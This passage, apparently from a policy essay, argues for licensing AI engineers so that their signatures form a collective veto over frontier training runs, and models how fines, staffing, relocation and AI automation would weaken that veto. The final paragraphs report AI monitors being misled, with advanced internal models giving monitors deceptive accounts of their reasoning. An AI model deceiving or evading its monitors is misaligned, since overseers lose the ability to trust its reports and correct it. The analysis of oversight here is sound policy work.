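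The same penalty looks much weaker when a release date is at stake. If the engineer owns shares worth $5 million and an early release would raise their value by 1 per cent, the gain is $50,000. The chance of a complaint would have to reach about 23 per cent before the expected penalty matched that gain. An executive without a licence could make the same gain and would face no professional penalty.

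Higher fines would hardly change this. British Columbia's maximum fine of $100,000, multiplied by the same two probabilities, adds only about $540. Regular inspections would have a much larger effect, since they could raise the chance that someone notices. The calculation leaves out public embarrassment and conscience, which may matter more to many engineers than money.

### A collective veto

The best argument for licensing, which does not depend on punishing anyone, is that a company would need its engineers' consent to start a frontier training run. Today, an engineer who refuses to help can resign or lose the job, and the run can start without them. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature before each run, engineers who refused together could stop the run.

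Licensed engineers could also act across companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he might try to co-ordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but that an agreement could be difficult to reach. Each company has to trust the others, and agreeing to limit output may breach competition law. If a statute allowed it, the profession could instead adopt one rule for every licence holder, so that no engineer would have to worry that a colleague at a rival company would sign off on work the rule prohibited.

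Some evidence suggests that engineers would support such a rule. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. But the letter did not ask for licences, and signing a letter is easier than blocking an employer's most important project.

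The law could require a licensed engineer's signature on documents that companies already prepare. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's leaders can currently overrule their safety advisers, but under such a law they would have to persuade an engineer to sign.

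The power this gave engineers would depend on how many people could sign. Suppose 100 engineers are qualified, the company needs only one signature, and each engineer has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, so the company would almost certainly find someone to sign.

Now suppose the law requires a separate signature for each of five subjects, such as security and monitoring, and the company has ten qualified engineers in each. If each engineer independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse in at least one subject, which would block the run, is about 88 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. This rule would therefore usually stop a run that nearly all the engineers opposed, but would rarely stop one that only half of them opposed.

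These probabilities are also assumptions, and real engineers would influence one another. Friends who discussed a run might all refuse it, or might all give in once a respected colleague had signed.

### Ways around the veto

The company's easiest response would be to replace staff. In the example with five subjects, doubling the number of qualified engineers in each subject from ten to twenty would cut the chance of a veto from 88 to 48 per cent, even if the new engineers were just as cautious. The company would probably hire less cautious ones. Resignations would have a similar effect, because the people who leave over safety are the ones most likely to refuse. Siddiqui reports that some OpenAI employees had resigned before Altman raised the idea of a pause.

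A regulator could slow this down by controlling who qualifies, and the law could forbid companies from firing an engineer for refusing. It would be much harder to stop a company from hiring only people who seemed likely to agree.

If the company wanted to avoid the rule badly enough, it could start the training run from a state or country that did not require a signature, perhaps without moving most of its researchers. A law could cover anyone in California who directed a training run elsewhere, but the company might then move those people too. A national law, like Sharma's federal licence, would stop the company from avoiding the rule by moving to another state, but not by moving to another country.

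Competition between firms would weaken engineers' veto even if nobody moved abroad. Engineers at a careful company might sign off for fear that a less careful foreign company would otherwise get ahead. Executives reason the same way, and a licence does not make that reasoning wrong. A common rule would help most if it covered every company close to the frontier, which would require an international agreement.

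AI that does the engineering itself could make the legal veto more important. If agents can prepare and run the training, a company needs fewer people's labour, so engineers would achieve little by refusing to work. A law that still required human signatures would preserve some of the engineers' power, but the company could keep only a few human engineers and choose them for their willingness to sign.

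Those engineers might also be unable to judge what they were signing. The records in the METR investigation were too long for people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called often unreliable. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed one of its incidents, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes gave monitors a deceptive account of their reasoning.

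A signer could still check some facts without relying on a model's account, such as whether technicians had physically disconnected the training computers from the internet. The signer would have much less evidence for judging whether the new model would be safe to use.
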